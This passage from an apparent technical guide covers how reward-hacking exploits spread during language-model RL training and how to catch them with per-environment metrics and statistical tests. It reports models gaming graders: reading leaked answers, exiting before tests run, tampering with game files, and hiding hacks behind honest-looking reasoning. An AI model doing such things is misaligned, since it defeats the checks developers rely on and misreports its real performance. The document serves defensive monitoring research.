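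The second experiment kept "silver" as the planted word and changed how the program turned the rules into a visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
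| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the model couldn't earn the visible reward and slowest when that reward could still improve. Prime Intellect describes this as competition for a limited training signal. When the visible reward provides no signal, the model learns from the hidden reward instead.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can produce this effect. Suppose the bonus w is 0.1 and one of eight rollouts contains the planted word. If all eight have the same visible reward, the bonus is the only difference between them, and the rollout with the word gets an advantage of 2.65. A bonus of any size would give the same result, because the division cancels w. If the visible rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average advantage from the word drops to about 1.

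The evidence is stronger for unreachable rewards than for saturated ones. Saturated runs were only 7 to 11 steps faster than the run that averaged over all rules, while the two runs with improvable rewards differed by 19 steps. Only one run is reported for each setting, so a difference of 7 steps could be chance.

The result for saturated rewards also depends on how the bonus works. "Silver" earns extra reward even in a text that satisfies every rule. With a pass-or-fail verifier, an exploit can't score higher than a correct answer, so it gains nothing once honest attempts always pass. Saturation is a concern when an exploit can score higher than the best honest answer, as when a grader rewards speed and the model can tamper with the clock. RE-Bench, with its impossibly high scores, was more like this than HCAST was.

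Two attempts to discourage the exploit appear to have made it spread faster. In one, the rules forbade any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". But so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible reward became harder to improve, and the model optimised the hidden one instead. In the other, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Use of "silver" rose sharply at step 41 with that prompt and at step 64 without it. A model with three billion parameters also hacked sooner with the prompt, at step 53 rather than 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even though the prompt mentioned them only to forbid them. If so, this would be a simple case of the priming that METR proposed. A prompt that gave permission to optimise for any scoring pattern sped up the exploit in the smaller model, but the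 larger one did not hack within 100 steps.

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups of rollouts. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, climbed steeply over about 20 steps and collapsed once nearly every response contained the word. In every run where the exploit took hold, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, which the company defines as the point where the share of responses containing the word passes 50% and stays above it. This is largely because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50%. The peak confirms that an exploit is spreading but gives no advance warning, and engineers could track the variance only for an exploit they already knew about.

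These experiments used one family of small models and an exploit that was a single word. A real exploit may take several actions, such as finding a file, reading it and hiding that it was read, and the model has to get them all right before it gets any reward. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the shape of the honest reward matters, but they provide little evidence about how many training steps a large model would need to learn a real exploit.

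### Where the first successes come from

Training can amplify an exploit only after the model has used it. In the hypothetical run, the four flawed environments supply about 82 rollouts per step. If the model uses the exploit in 0.1% of them, it will do so about once every 12 steps. If it uses the exploit in one rollout in a million, the chance of it appearing at all in 500 steps is only about 4%. Prime Intellect is right that the mathematics doesn't make a rare exploit safe, but a finite run will probably end before the model uses a sufficiently rare one, as long as nothing else raises the probability.

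Work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, shows how much starting probabilities can differ. Its researchers generated 1,200 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit, each with a checker vulnerable to just one kind. They then trained a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of some exploits and tested it on others, with a hint in each problem about how to cheat. At the first checkpoint, the model had used only two exploits, of different kinds, in about 10,000 attempts. Four other kinds, generally more complicated, didn't appear until at least the 25th training step. By step 228, the model was exploiting the checker in 61% of attempts.

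The early exploits looked accidental. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass", and found none in 62.5% of the successful exploits at step 15, but in only 16.7% by step 44. At first, ordinary attempts to solve the problem sometimes produced code that happened to fool the checker, and deliberate exploits came later. The model learned by imitating examples, so the timing may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Still, the finding suggests that a model can exploit a checker without setting out to cheat, if the checker has a flaw that ordinary attempts sometimes trigger.

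EleutherAI also tried to estimate the probability of exploits while they were still rare, by starting the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to them. For early checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds to 100,000. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would emerge, but mainly in an easy test that compared a model trained to exploit with others that weren't. For now, developers can't reliably measure how likely an exploit is before they have seen it.

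### Likely hosts

Exploits are most likely to take hold in tasks where the model can find one by chance and rarely succeeds without it. The model is more likely to find an exploit if it can read an answer file or scoring script, especially if it has tools for searching its surroundings. It rarely succeeds without one if the task is well beyond its ability. The risk is greater still if the same short action works on every prompt in an environment, because each success then reinforces that action for all of them, while legitimate solutions may have little in common.

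On this account, METR's explanations for the gap in hacking between HCAST and RE-Bench are compatible. Visible scoring code and different scaffolding would mainly raise p, the chance that the model tries the exploit, while greater difficulty would raise A, the exploit's advantage. Because p and A multiply, modest differences between tasks can produce very uneven hacking.

Suppose that in one environment honest attempts pass 5% of the time and the model uses an exploit in 1% of rollouts. In another, honest attempts pass 90% of the time and the model uses an exploit in 0.1% of rollouts. With groups of eight rollouts, the first exploit initially grows about 100 times as fast. It could appear in most rollouts within a few hundred steps, while the second might still be rare when the run ends. Prompt filters that favour tasks with mixed results can widen the gap, because they drop tasks the model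 can't solve honestly until an exploit begins to succeed, then select those tasks more often.

Exploits are less likely to take hold in moderately difficult tasks, but they still can. When honest attempts pass half the time, a rare exploit that always passes still has an average advantage of 0.92. Developers can lower the risk by choosing tasks the model can learn, but an exploit the model finds early can still take hold before it learns to solve the task honestly.

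## Splitting training metrics by task and environment

An engineer can undo the dilution by computing each metric separately for each kind of task. In each of the four flawed environments of the hypothetical run, the pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.95, which anyone looking at one of those curves would notice. But there are 200 curves to check, and the engineer doesn't know in advance which four matter.

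### Tagging rollouts

Before training, the team attaches tags to each prompt. The trainer copies these tags to every rollout on that prompt. After each step, the logging code groups the rollouts by tag and computes each metric for each group. It should also record the number of prompts in each group, because a pass rate from two prompts is far less reliable than one from fifty.

The most obvious tag is the environment. The grader's version matters too, since a team may fix a grader mid-run. If a pass rate jumps at the step when the team switches to a new version, the likely cause is the grader, not the model. A tag for the prompt's source, such as the dataset or supplier, can reveal a mistake that one supplier made in several environments.

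Difficulty is the easiest tag to get wrong. The team should measure it once, by having the starting model attempt each prompt several times, and then keep it fixed. If the trainer keeps re-estimating difficulty from recent pass rates, a prompt moves from the hard group to the easy group as soon as an exploit works on it, so the hard group never shows a jump in pass rate. Yet the hard group is where a jump is most likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and made the games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models they tested used the exploits more as the games got harder.

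### What a confined exploit does to each metric

The table shows one flawed environment in the hypothetical run over time. It assumes that all its prompts have the same pass rate, that the share of rollouts using the exploit rises from 1% to 90%, and that hacked responses are 100 tokens long and all others are 1,000.

| Metric in the flawed environment | Before | After | On the way |
|---|---|---|---|
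| Pass rate | 0.20 | 0.95 | rises throughout |
| Variance of reward within a group | 0.14 | 0.04 | peaks at 0.22 when half the rollouts pass |
| Groups in which all eight pass | almost none | 66% | still 0.4% when half the rollouts pass |
| Groups in which all eight fail | 17% | almost none | falls early |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | at least 3.8 nats per response | rises throughout |
| Entropy | 0.40 nats per token | 0.10 nats per token | may rise slightly first |
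| Mean response length | 991 tokens | 190 tokens | falls throughout |

Within-group variance is awkward to use as an alarm because it rises and then falls as a hack takes over. *Training Metrics*, verl-omni's guide to training diffusion models, describes a falling standard deviation within groups as an early warning that rewards are saturating, typically followed by a spike in the share of groups with no variance. That order holds for the second half of the takeover, but in an environment that starts at a pass rate of 0.20, the standard deviation rises first. The guide also gives 0.5 as an example of a worryingly high share of groups without variance. With groups of eight, the flawed environment reaches that share only once its pass rate exceeds 0.92.

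Groups whose samples all pass need to be counted separately from groups whose samples all fail. Hugging Face's trainer combines them in one figure, the fraction of samples whose group has no variation in reward. If an exploit raises an environment's pass rate from 1% to 99%, that figure is 92% both before and after.

A reward hack can make responses shorter or longer. Copying an answer takes few tokens, but searching a file system for the scoring script may add tool calls and tokens.

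Learning to solve a task properly causes most of the same changes as learning to hack it. A sudden change in response length is a better sign of a hack than the others, because a model that reasons through a problem has to write the reasoning down. But models can also drop unnecessary steps as they improve.

### Summaries that keep the extremes

Seven metrics in 200 environments make 1,400 curves, too many to read every day. The team needs a summary that doesn't average away the extremes again.

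The simplest is a list of the environments whose pass rates changed most. The logging code compares each environment's pass rate over the last 50 steps with its pass rate over the previous 50, and prints the ten largest rises and the ten largest falls. All four flawed environments would be at the top of the list.

A chart of quantiles across environments takes less space, but the quantile has to be high enough to register a few environments. Four environments out of 200 are the top 2%, so the 99th percentile of the changes in pass rate would jump, while the 90th would barely move. The chart also has to show quantiles of changes rather than levels. Many unhacked environments in the hypothetical run already have pass rates near 1, so a hacked environment at 0.95 would not stand out.

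Raw changes favour small strata, whose pass rates jump around by chance. Dividing each change by its standard error corrects for this, and the team can then plot the largest result as a single curve:

maximum standardised change = max over k of |change in rₖ| / (standard error of that change)

Over 50 steps, each environment in the hypothetical run supplies about 128 prompts. For one environment, the difference between two 50-step windows has a standard error of about 0.047, so the exploit's rise of 0.75 is about 16 standard errors. The same exploit shifted the mean reward of the whole run by less than five standard errors. With 200 environments, chance alone will often produce a maximum shift of about three standard errors.

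The fourth summary breaks down the rise in mean reward by stratum. If the mix of prompts stays the same, stratum k contributes its share of the prompts times the change in its mean reward, wₖ × (change in rₖ), and these contributions add up to the change in the overall mean. Suppose the exploit spreads while honest learning continues at its usual pace, so the overall mean rises by 0.030 instead of 0.015.

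| Stratum | Share of prompts | Change in pass rate | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flawed environment | 0.5% | +0.75 | +0.00375 |
| All four flawed environments | 2% | +0.75 | +0.015 |
| The other 196 environments | 98% | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Whole run | 100% | +0.030 | +0.030 |

The curve for the whole run shows only a period of faster learning, but the breakdown shows that 2% of the prompts accounted for half of that learning. Each flawed environment contributed about 49 times as much as an average sound one.

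The breakdown also exposes the false plateau, in which losses in 20 honest environments cancel the exploit's gain. The mean doesn't move, but the breakdown shows four contributions of +0.00375 and 20 of −0.00075. The team should report contributions in absolute terms because percentages of a total near zero would be meaningless.

If the mix of prompts changes as well, each stratum contributes two terms:

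contribution of k = (average wₖ) × (change in rₖ) + (average rₖ) × (change in wₖ)

Each average is of the values before and after. The second term is the part of the rise that comes from drawing more or fewer prompts from the stratum rather than from learning.

Small strata count for little in a breakdown, so an exploit confined to 0.05% of the prompts would contribute almost nothing even at full strength. The standardised change could still reveal it if the run had sampled enough of those prompts.

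### What open training frameworks log

The open-source trainers differ a good deal in how much they split metrics by default. Prime Intellect's prime-rl does the most. It logs reward, rollout length, truncation, number of turns and entropy for each environment as well as for the whole run. For each rollout metric, it gives the mean, maximum, minimum, and 10th and 90th percentiles. A run with several environments can produce thousands of series, so it also creates an overview page with a small selection of them.

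Those percentiles are computed across rollouts, not across environments, and they are not very informative when the reward is either 0 or 1. In a flawed environment, the 90th percentile of reward is 1 both before and after the exploit spreads. The 10th percentile changes from 0 to 1 only when more than 90% of rollouts pass.

Prime-rl also logs a KL divergence for each environment, but this compares the model being trained with the slightly older copy that produced the rollouts, not with the reference model. It is meant to warn of instability and doesn't accumulate over the run. If the exploit's log-odds rose evenly over 50 steps, this change would add at most about 0.002 nats per response to the KL between one step's model and the next, while the KL from the reference model would reach 3.8.

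The trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library logs the mean reward for each reward function, but logs entropy, length and KL only for the whole batch. The library's guide, *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, describes how to separate reward by environment. Each prompt carries a label for its environment, and each environment has its own reward function, which returns nothing for prompts from other environments. The guide's example trains one model on Wordle and on Catch, a game of moving a paddle under a falling ball. It advises users to watch the separate rewards, because the combined reward alternates between environments and can look noisy. Writing these functions by hand is manageable for two environments, but a team with 200 would probably generate them automatically.

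Another widely used trainer, verl, breaks down its validation metrics by source but not its training metrics for reward, length, entropy and KL, according to *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to its settings and metrics. The source label already exists, since verl by default uses a field called "data_source" to choose the reward function. An engineer who turns on the option to save rollouts to disk should be able to compute the training breakdown afterwards.

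| Metric during training | prime-rl | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | by environment | by reward function | whole batch |
| Response length | by environment | whole batch | whole batch |
| Entropy | by environment | whole batch | whole batch, off by default |
| KL from the reference model | not in the main list | whole batch, off by default | whole batch, off by default |

### Why no split can prove a hack

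Moya and colleagues proved that a training record with verdicts from only one verifier isn't enough to determine whether accepted responses are hacks. Their definition of the record includes every prompt, response and verdict, the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, and anything calculated from them. Pass rates by environment are calculated from this record, so the theorem still applies however finely a team splits it.

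The proof compares two worlds in which the model reads the answer from a file in its environment. The prompts, the file and the verifier are the same in both. In the first world, the designers meant the file as a permitted resource, and every accepted response is a legitimate solution. In the second, they left the file there by accident, and most accepted responses are hacks.

If a training run in each world starts from the same model with the same random seeds, both runs draw the same first prompt and produce the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, so the trainer makes the same update, and both runs begin the second step with identical models. By induction, their records match at every step. A detector that uses only the record must therefore give the same result in both worlds, and it will be wrong in one of them, because an alarm is wrong in the first world and silence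 is wrong in the second.

Even without matched random seeds, the two records have the same probability distribution, so the detector's chance of catching the hacks equals its chance of a false alarm. A longer run doesn't help, because every new verdict comes from the same verifier.

Moya and colleagues also rule out a guarantee of finding the hacks when the team already knows that some exist. For any labelling that makes some accepted responses correct and others wrong, swapping all the labels gives a second labelling that also includes hacks and produces the same record. A monitor therefore makes the same guess about a given response under both labellings, and the guess is right under one and wrong under the other. Its two error probabilities add up to 1, so under at least one labelling it does no better than a coin toss.

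These results rule out a method that works for every labelling the verifier allows. As Moya and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor can still succeed on a particular task, and knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings that the proof depends on. A tag can record such knowledge. For example, if a team includes and tags some prompts that it knows have no solution, every accepted response to them is a hack, so a pass rate above zero on those prompts shows that hacking occurred. The team must know from another source that the prompts can't be solved, because the verifier's verdicts don't reveal it.

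The theorem also assumes that the verifier never changes. When a team repairs a grader and runs the new version on old rollouts, it gets information that the original record did not contain.

### What a local jump is worth

A sudden rise in one environment is still evidence of a hack if the engineer has some idea of how honest learning looks. Suppose that 2% of environments have an exploitable flaw, and that the pass rate jumps by at least 0.5 within 50 steps in half of the flawed environments but in only 1% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an environment with such a jump is flawed is

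(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The jump raised the probability from 2% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, in which the model, prompts and verifier are fixed and only which answers are right varies. The engineer's figures come from experience with other environments, where people did find out which answers were right.

The probability that a jump indicates a hack depends heavily on how often honest learning also produces jumps. If 10% of sound environments show one, the probability drops to about 9%. Honest jumps do happen. For example, a model that keeps losing marks for formatting its answers wrongly can go from mostly failing to mostly passing within a few steps of learning the right format. The shape of the curve doesn't distinguish honest learning from hacking either. The trainer rewards an honest method in the same way as an exploit, so an honest method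 that works on every prompt also spreads slowly while it is rare and then quickly.

A jump in an environment's pass rate is more likely to come from a hack if responses became much shorter at the same step, or if the pass rate overtook that of an easier environment that tests the same skill. A hack is less likely if the model also improved on several related environments with different verifiers.

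Even an inconclusive jump helps auditors decide where to look. After the exploit has spread, hacks make up about 3.5% of all accepted rollouts in the hypothetical run, so an auditor who reads ten of them at random has a 70% chance of seeing no hack. In a flawed environment, about 95% of accepted rollouts are hacks, and an auditor who reads just three at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing no hack.

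### The gap to an independent check

A stronger signal comes from running a second check alongside the verifier and never using it for reward. For each stratum, the team tracks

gap = share of rollouts that the verifier accepts and the independent check rejects

If the check is accurate, the gap is the share of rollouts that are hacks. It stays near zero while a model learns to solve tasks without hacking, even if the pass rate rises quickly. In a flawed environment in the hypothetical run, the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.90. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement experiment, it reached about 97 percentage points.

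The right check depends on the hack. A model that copies a leaked answer usually gives the correct answer, so comparing it with a second answer key would not reveal the copying. The team would have to read the transcript for signs of copying, or run the same prompts in an environment without the leaked file and see whether the pass rate drops. Hidden tests may be enough to catch a program that passes only the visible tests.

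If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, an environment without the exploit whose pass rate climbs from 0.20 to 0.95 would show a gap that grows from 0.01 to almost 0.05. That is still far below the exploited environment's gap of 0.90. But pooling the gap over the whole run would dilute the exploit's effect again. The exploit would add 0.018 to the pooled gap, while wrong rejections in the other environments, at an average pass rate of 0.50, would add about 0.025.

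A team that already knows about an exploit can count its uses directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems and left three known loopholes in the grading. One let a program exit with a success code before the tests had run. During training, they logged the rate of reward hacking alongside KL and searched the models' reasoning for words related to hacking.

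The word search was the less reliable of the two. In runs with a KL penalty, some models used a loophole while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. A team that relied on the search would have underestimated how much these models hacked.

Counts of known exploits should also be split by exploit. Roth and colleagues put a simulated file system around each of their games and planted files in it, so that a program could flag every hack without a human or language model judge. They tested finished models, not models in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8% of its trials but exploited a bug in the game's code in 36%. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials and tampered with them in 5.7%. Averages over all four kinds of hack, 9.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.9% for GLM-5.1, hide these differences.

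Direct counts miss exploits that the team didn't anticipate. An independent check can catch those too, unless it shares the verifier's flaw. In TRL, a team could probably add one as an extra reward function with a weight of zero, so that its results are logged but don't affect training. The team can focus time-consuming checks, such as reading transcripts, on the environments with the largest recent jumps. It should still sample a few rollouts from the rest, because an exploit that was already common at the start of the run produces no jump.

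## The statistical cost of splitting metrics by task

Splitting a metric by environment makes each curve noisier, because each is computed from far fewer prompts than the curve for the whole run. The engineer also has many more curves to check, and some of them will jump by chance.

### Noise within one environment

In the hypothetical run, each environment supplies an average of 2.56 prompts per step (512 / 200). If pass rates vary as much within an environment as across the run, one environment's pass rate in one step has a standard error of 0.35 / √2.56, or about 0.22. The standard error for the whole batch is 0.0155, about 14 times smaller. An environment with a true pass rate of 0.50 will often have a measured pass rate of 0.3 in one step and 0.7 in the next. Each environment will also get no prompts in about 8% of steps, so at any step about 15 of the 200 curves have a gap.

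Each environment supplies about 20 rollouts per step, and it is tempting to treat these as the sample size. With an average pass rate of 0.50, 20 independent rollouts would have a standard error of only 0.11. But the eight rollouts on one prompt share that prompt's difficulty. If the model always solves a prompt, the first rollout already shows what the other seven will show. For n prompts with G rollouts each, the variance of the environment's pass rate is

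variance = (1 / n) × (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / G)

The variance between prompts is 0.35², or 0.1225. A pass-or-fail score with a mean of 0.50 has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.1275 within prompts. The standard error is therefore 0.23, so the 20 rollouts give about as much precision as five independent ones. Doubling the rollouts per prompt to 16 would reduce the variance of the estimated mean by only 6%, while doubling the number of prompts would halve it.

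Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the same split for benchmark questions and warned against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between scores within a group. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, it was three times the naive standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, accounts for the same correlation by resampling whole groups instead of single answers. In a training run, each group should include at least all the answers to one prompt. If an environment builds 30 tasks from one code repository, the group may have to be the whole repository, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

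A team can remove much of this noise by subtracting each prompt's pass rate under the starting model, which it should already have measured to tag difficulty. This pairing removes the noise that comes from drawing easy or hard prompts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An analysis that ignored which questions the runs shared found no meaningful difference between them on a coding benchmark. Comparing them question by question gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. In the hypothetical run, with eight rollouts per prompt before and during training, pairing could reduce an environment's standard error from 0.23 to about 0.11 in the best case, where every prompt improves by the same amount.

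The calculations below use the unpaired figure of 0.35 per prompt and leave out rollout noise, which would add about 13% to the number of steps.

### Two hundred comparisons, a thousand times

An engineer who tests one environment once for a rise in its pass rate, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, would set the alarm threshold at 1.64 standard errors. Using that threshold on 200 environments in which nothing has changed would produce about ten false alarms. Even a few comparisons can cause this problem. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) give the example of a childcare programme at eight sites, where separate 5% tests have a 34% chance of at least one false positive.

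The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so 200 tests at 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 each have an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.48 standard errors with probability 0.00025, so the threshold becomes 3.48. If the engineer checks all 200 environments at each of 1,000 steps, there are 200,000 tests, so each can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.00000025 and the threshold rises to 5.03.

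For a 90% chance of an alarm, the true rise has to exceed the threshold by another 1.28 standard errors. With 200 environments and a single look, a rise of d must therefore equal 3.48 + 1.28 = 4.76 standard errors. After s steps, an environment's standard error is 0.35 / √(2.56 s), so

s = (4.76 × 0.35 / d)² / 2.56

For a rise of 0.10 this gives 109 steps, and for the full exploit's rise of 0.75 it gives 2.

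| Tests | Threshold in standard errors | Steps to detect a rise of 0.10 | Steps to detect a rise of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, one look | 1.64 | 41 | 1 |
| 200 environments, one look | 3.48 | 109 | 2 |
| 200 environments, each of 1,000 steps | 5.03 | 191 | 4 |

Going from one test to 200,000 multiplies the required data by less than five, because the tails of a normal distribution are so thin that the threshold grows slowly. The calculation is weakest in those tails, since a mean over five or ten prompts isn't normally distributed that far out. Five standard errors of a single step's pass rate would be 1.1, but a pass rate can rise by at most 1, so one step can never trigger the strictest alarm.

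These figures assume that the engineer knows the environment's earlier pass rate exactly. If the baseline is an average over a window of the same length, the variance of the difference doubles, and detecting a rise of 0.10 at one planned look takes 217 steps on each side. Dividing by 200,000 overcorrects when the engineer uses a sliding window, because consecutive 50-step windows share 49 of their steps. Correcting only for the 20 non-overlapping windows in a 1,000-step run would give a threshold of 4.2, so the right value is between 4.2 and 5.03.

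A rise of 0.10 corresponds to an exploit that the model uses in about 13% of rollouts. An exploit at that level is growing fast. In Prime Intellect's experiments with a planted word, most of the spread took about 20 steps. An alarm that needs 109 steps to detect a steady rate of 13% will almost certainly go off only after the exploit has become dominant. Splitting the pass rate by environment can reveal an exploit within a few steps of it becoming dominant, but with this batch size it can't give much advance warning.

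### Adding up the evidence or taking the largest

An engineer who wants a single alarm for the whole run can base it on the sum of the standardised changes in all 200 environments or on the largest change. Using the run's mean reward amounts to using the sum, since with equal environments the mean is the sum divided by 200.

Suppose m of 200 environments each shift by the same number of standard errors. The sum of the 200 independent standardised changes has a standard deviation of √200, so a 5% test on the sum has 90% power when each of the m shifts by 2.93 × √200 / m standard errors. The test on the largest change needs a change above 3.48 standard errors in at least one of the m.

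| Environments with the exploit | Shift needed by the largest-change test | Shift needed by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 41 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| 18 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The amount of data goes up with the square of the shift, so with four flawed environments the sum needs nearly ten times as many steps as the largest change. Once an exploit works in more than about 18 environments, the sum is better.

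Another disadvantage of the sum in a training run is that it is sensitive to honest learning. If honest learning raises every pass rate by 0.015 over 50 steps, each environment moves by about half a standard error, which hardly affects the largest change, but the sum moves by about seven standard errors. Testing the sum against a fixed baseline would therefore set off an alarm in any run where the model is learning.

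Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out what is detectable as the number of tests n goes to infinity. In their model, about n^(1−β) of the tests have a true shift of √(2r log n) standard errors and the rest have none. The exponent β measures how rare the shifts are, and r measures their size. When β is above ½, so that fewer than about √n tests have a shift, adding up the evidence from all the tests fails. The largest value succeeds if

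r > (1 − √(1 − β))²

When β is at least ¾, no test can do better than that. Between ½ and ¾, the best tests need a smaller shift, only r > β − ½. With 200 environments, β = ½ corresponds to about 14 flawed environments and β = ¾ to about 4. Exactly four flawed environments give β ≈ 0.74, just below the ¾ at which the largest change becomes the best choice.

In the range between 4 and 14 environments, Donoho and Jin recommend higher criticism, an idea they took from the statistician John Tukey. It counts how many tests are significant at some level α and compares that share with what chance would produce:

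HC = max over α of √n × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

If 18 of 200 environments were significant at the 5% level instead of the expected 10, that level alone would give a value of 2.6. Tukey suggested treating 2 or more as a sign of something beyond chance, although taking the maximum over many levels requires a higher threshold. The test can detect a problem when no single environment stands out, but then the engineer still has to find the flawed ones.

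The theory is only a loose guide for 200 environments. Donoho and Jin's simulation used a million tests, and they calculated that for some weak shifts even ten billion tests would not raise the statistic clearly above noise. They left open whether their results hold in practice for small samples.

Simulations with fewer streams show the same general pattern. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2012) monitored 100 streams of normally distributed data for an upward shift of one standard deviation. They set each method's threshold so that false alarms came about 5,000 steps apart, then measured the average delay before a true alarm.

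| Streams that shifted | Largest | Sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 steps | 52.3 steps | 31.6 steps |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Their sum adds the squares of upward shifts and ignores downward ones. A few large shifts therefore count for more than in a plain average, and the sum performs as well as the largest value when only about three streams have shifted. The mixture assumes that a certain fraction of streams has shifted, here 10%, and gives little weight to streams with weak evidence. It always performed nearly as well as the best method, even when the assumed fraction was badly wrong.

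*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) uses a similar compromise, averaging two measures of evidence, one suited to a few changed streams and one to many. In simulations with 250 streams, multiplying the evidence across streams detected the change fastest when 75% of streams had changed, but failed to raise an alarm within 1,000 steps when very few had. The averaged test nearly matched the better method in both cases.

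The largest change in any single task's metric is a sound default for detecting an exploit confined to a few tasks. A team should still watch the pooled curves for exploits that work on nearly every task, such as the responses containing only an opening phrase that fooled a language model judge.

### Partial pooling

A different response to noise is to let environments borrow information from one another. Partial pooling moves each environment's estimated change towards the average change:

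pooled estimate = m + (τ² / (τ² + s²)) × (observed change − m)

Here m is the average change across environments, τ is the standard deviation of the true changes, and s is the standard error of this environment's estimate. Noisier estimates move further toward m. Gelman and colleagues argue that a model of this kind usually makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because it shrinks the chance extremes that would otherwise cause false alarms.

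Their argument works well when the true effects are similar, as they might be across eight sites of one childcare programme, but a confined exploit produces a change unlike the others. Suppose honest changes over 50 steps average 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each environment's change has a standard error of 0.047. Pooling then gives the environment's own data a weight of about 0.29 and shrinks the exploit's rise of 0.75 to 0.23. That would still be the largest estimate if every environment had the same number of prompts. But if the flawed environment had a tenth of the usual prompts, the same rise would shrink to 0.04, slightly below the pooled estimate for a normal-sized environment that rose by 0.12. Before pooling, the small environment's rise was five standard errors and the other's was fewer than three.

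Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) points out that the James–Stein estimator, the classic shrinkage method, lowers the total error but can raise it for individual units. Outliers are the units that matter when looking for exploits, and *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review for economists, notes that guarantees for every unit, outliers included, are harder to obtain.

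Pericchi and Pérez (2025) discuss this difficulty as the "Clemente problem" in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. The name refers to a baseball player whose exceptional batting record ordinary shrinkage pulls too far towards the average. Their solution is to assume a heavy-tailed distribution of true effects. Under a normal distribution, a change of 0.75 would be more than 24 standard deviations from the mean, so the model treats most of it as noise. A heavy-tailed distribution allows for rare large changes and leaves such a value nearly intact, but it also preserves more of the large chance fluctuations. Partial pooling is therefore useful for describing progress in ordinary environments, but a team that uses it for alarms should also keep the unpooled standardised changes.

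### Longer windows

Averaging over more steps reduces noise but delays the alarm. With the threshold of 3.48, a 109-step window is long enough to detect a rise of 0.10. If the exploit's full rise of 0.75 begins just after such a window has filled, the window's mean takes about 11 steps to cross the threshold, because at first nearly all of its data come from before the exploit. A two-step window would detect the same rise in two steps.

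Honest learning also accumulates over a long window. At the earlier pace of 0.015 every 50 steps, an average environment improves by about 0.03 over 109 steps, which is a third of the rise the window is supposed to detect. Some environments will improve much faster.

A team can run several window lengths side by side, so that short windows detect large jumps quickly and long ones detect small, lasting shifts. Using three lengths triples the number of tests, but this raises the threshold only from 3.48 to about 3.8.

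### Tolerating some false alarms

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is a stricter standard than most teams need. An engineer who investigates 20 flagged environments and finds that one is sound has wasted little time. Procedures that control the false discovery rate instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the environments from smallest p-value to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 200, and flags the first k environments.

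If four environments show strong evidence together, each needs a p-value of only 0.001, or 3.09 standard errors instead of 3.48. Detecting a rise of 0.10 then takes 92 steps instead of 109. The saving is modest because few environments are flawed. Donoho and Jin proved that, in the limit, false discovery rate control can detect that something is wrong only when a test of the largest value can too. False discovery rate control does flag more environments once several show strong evidence.

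Repeated checking undermines the guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider an engineer who watches a run with no exploits and stops at the first alarm. Every environment flagged is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%. This holds for any procedure with a finite average wait before its first false alarm, even if that wait is 10,000 steps.

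### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Ordinary p-values are valid for a sample size that the engineer fixes in advance. An engineer who keeps collecting data and checks after every observation will eventually get a p-value below any fixed level, even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of fair bets.

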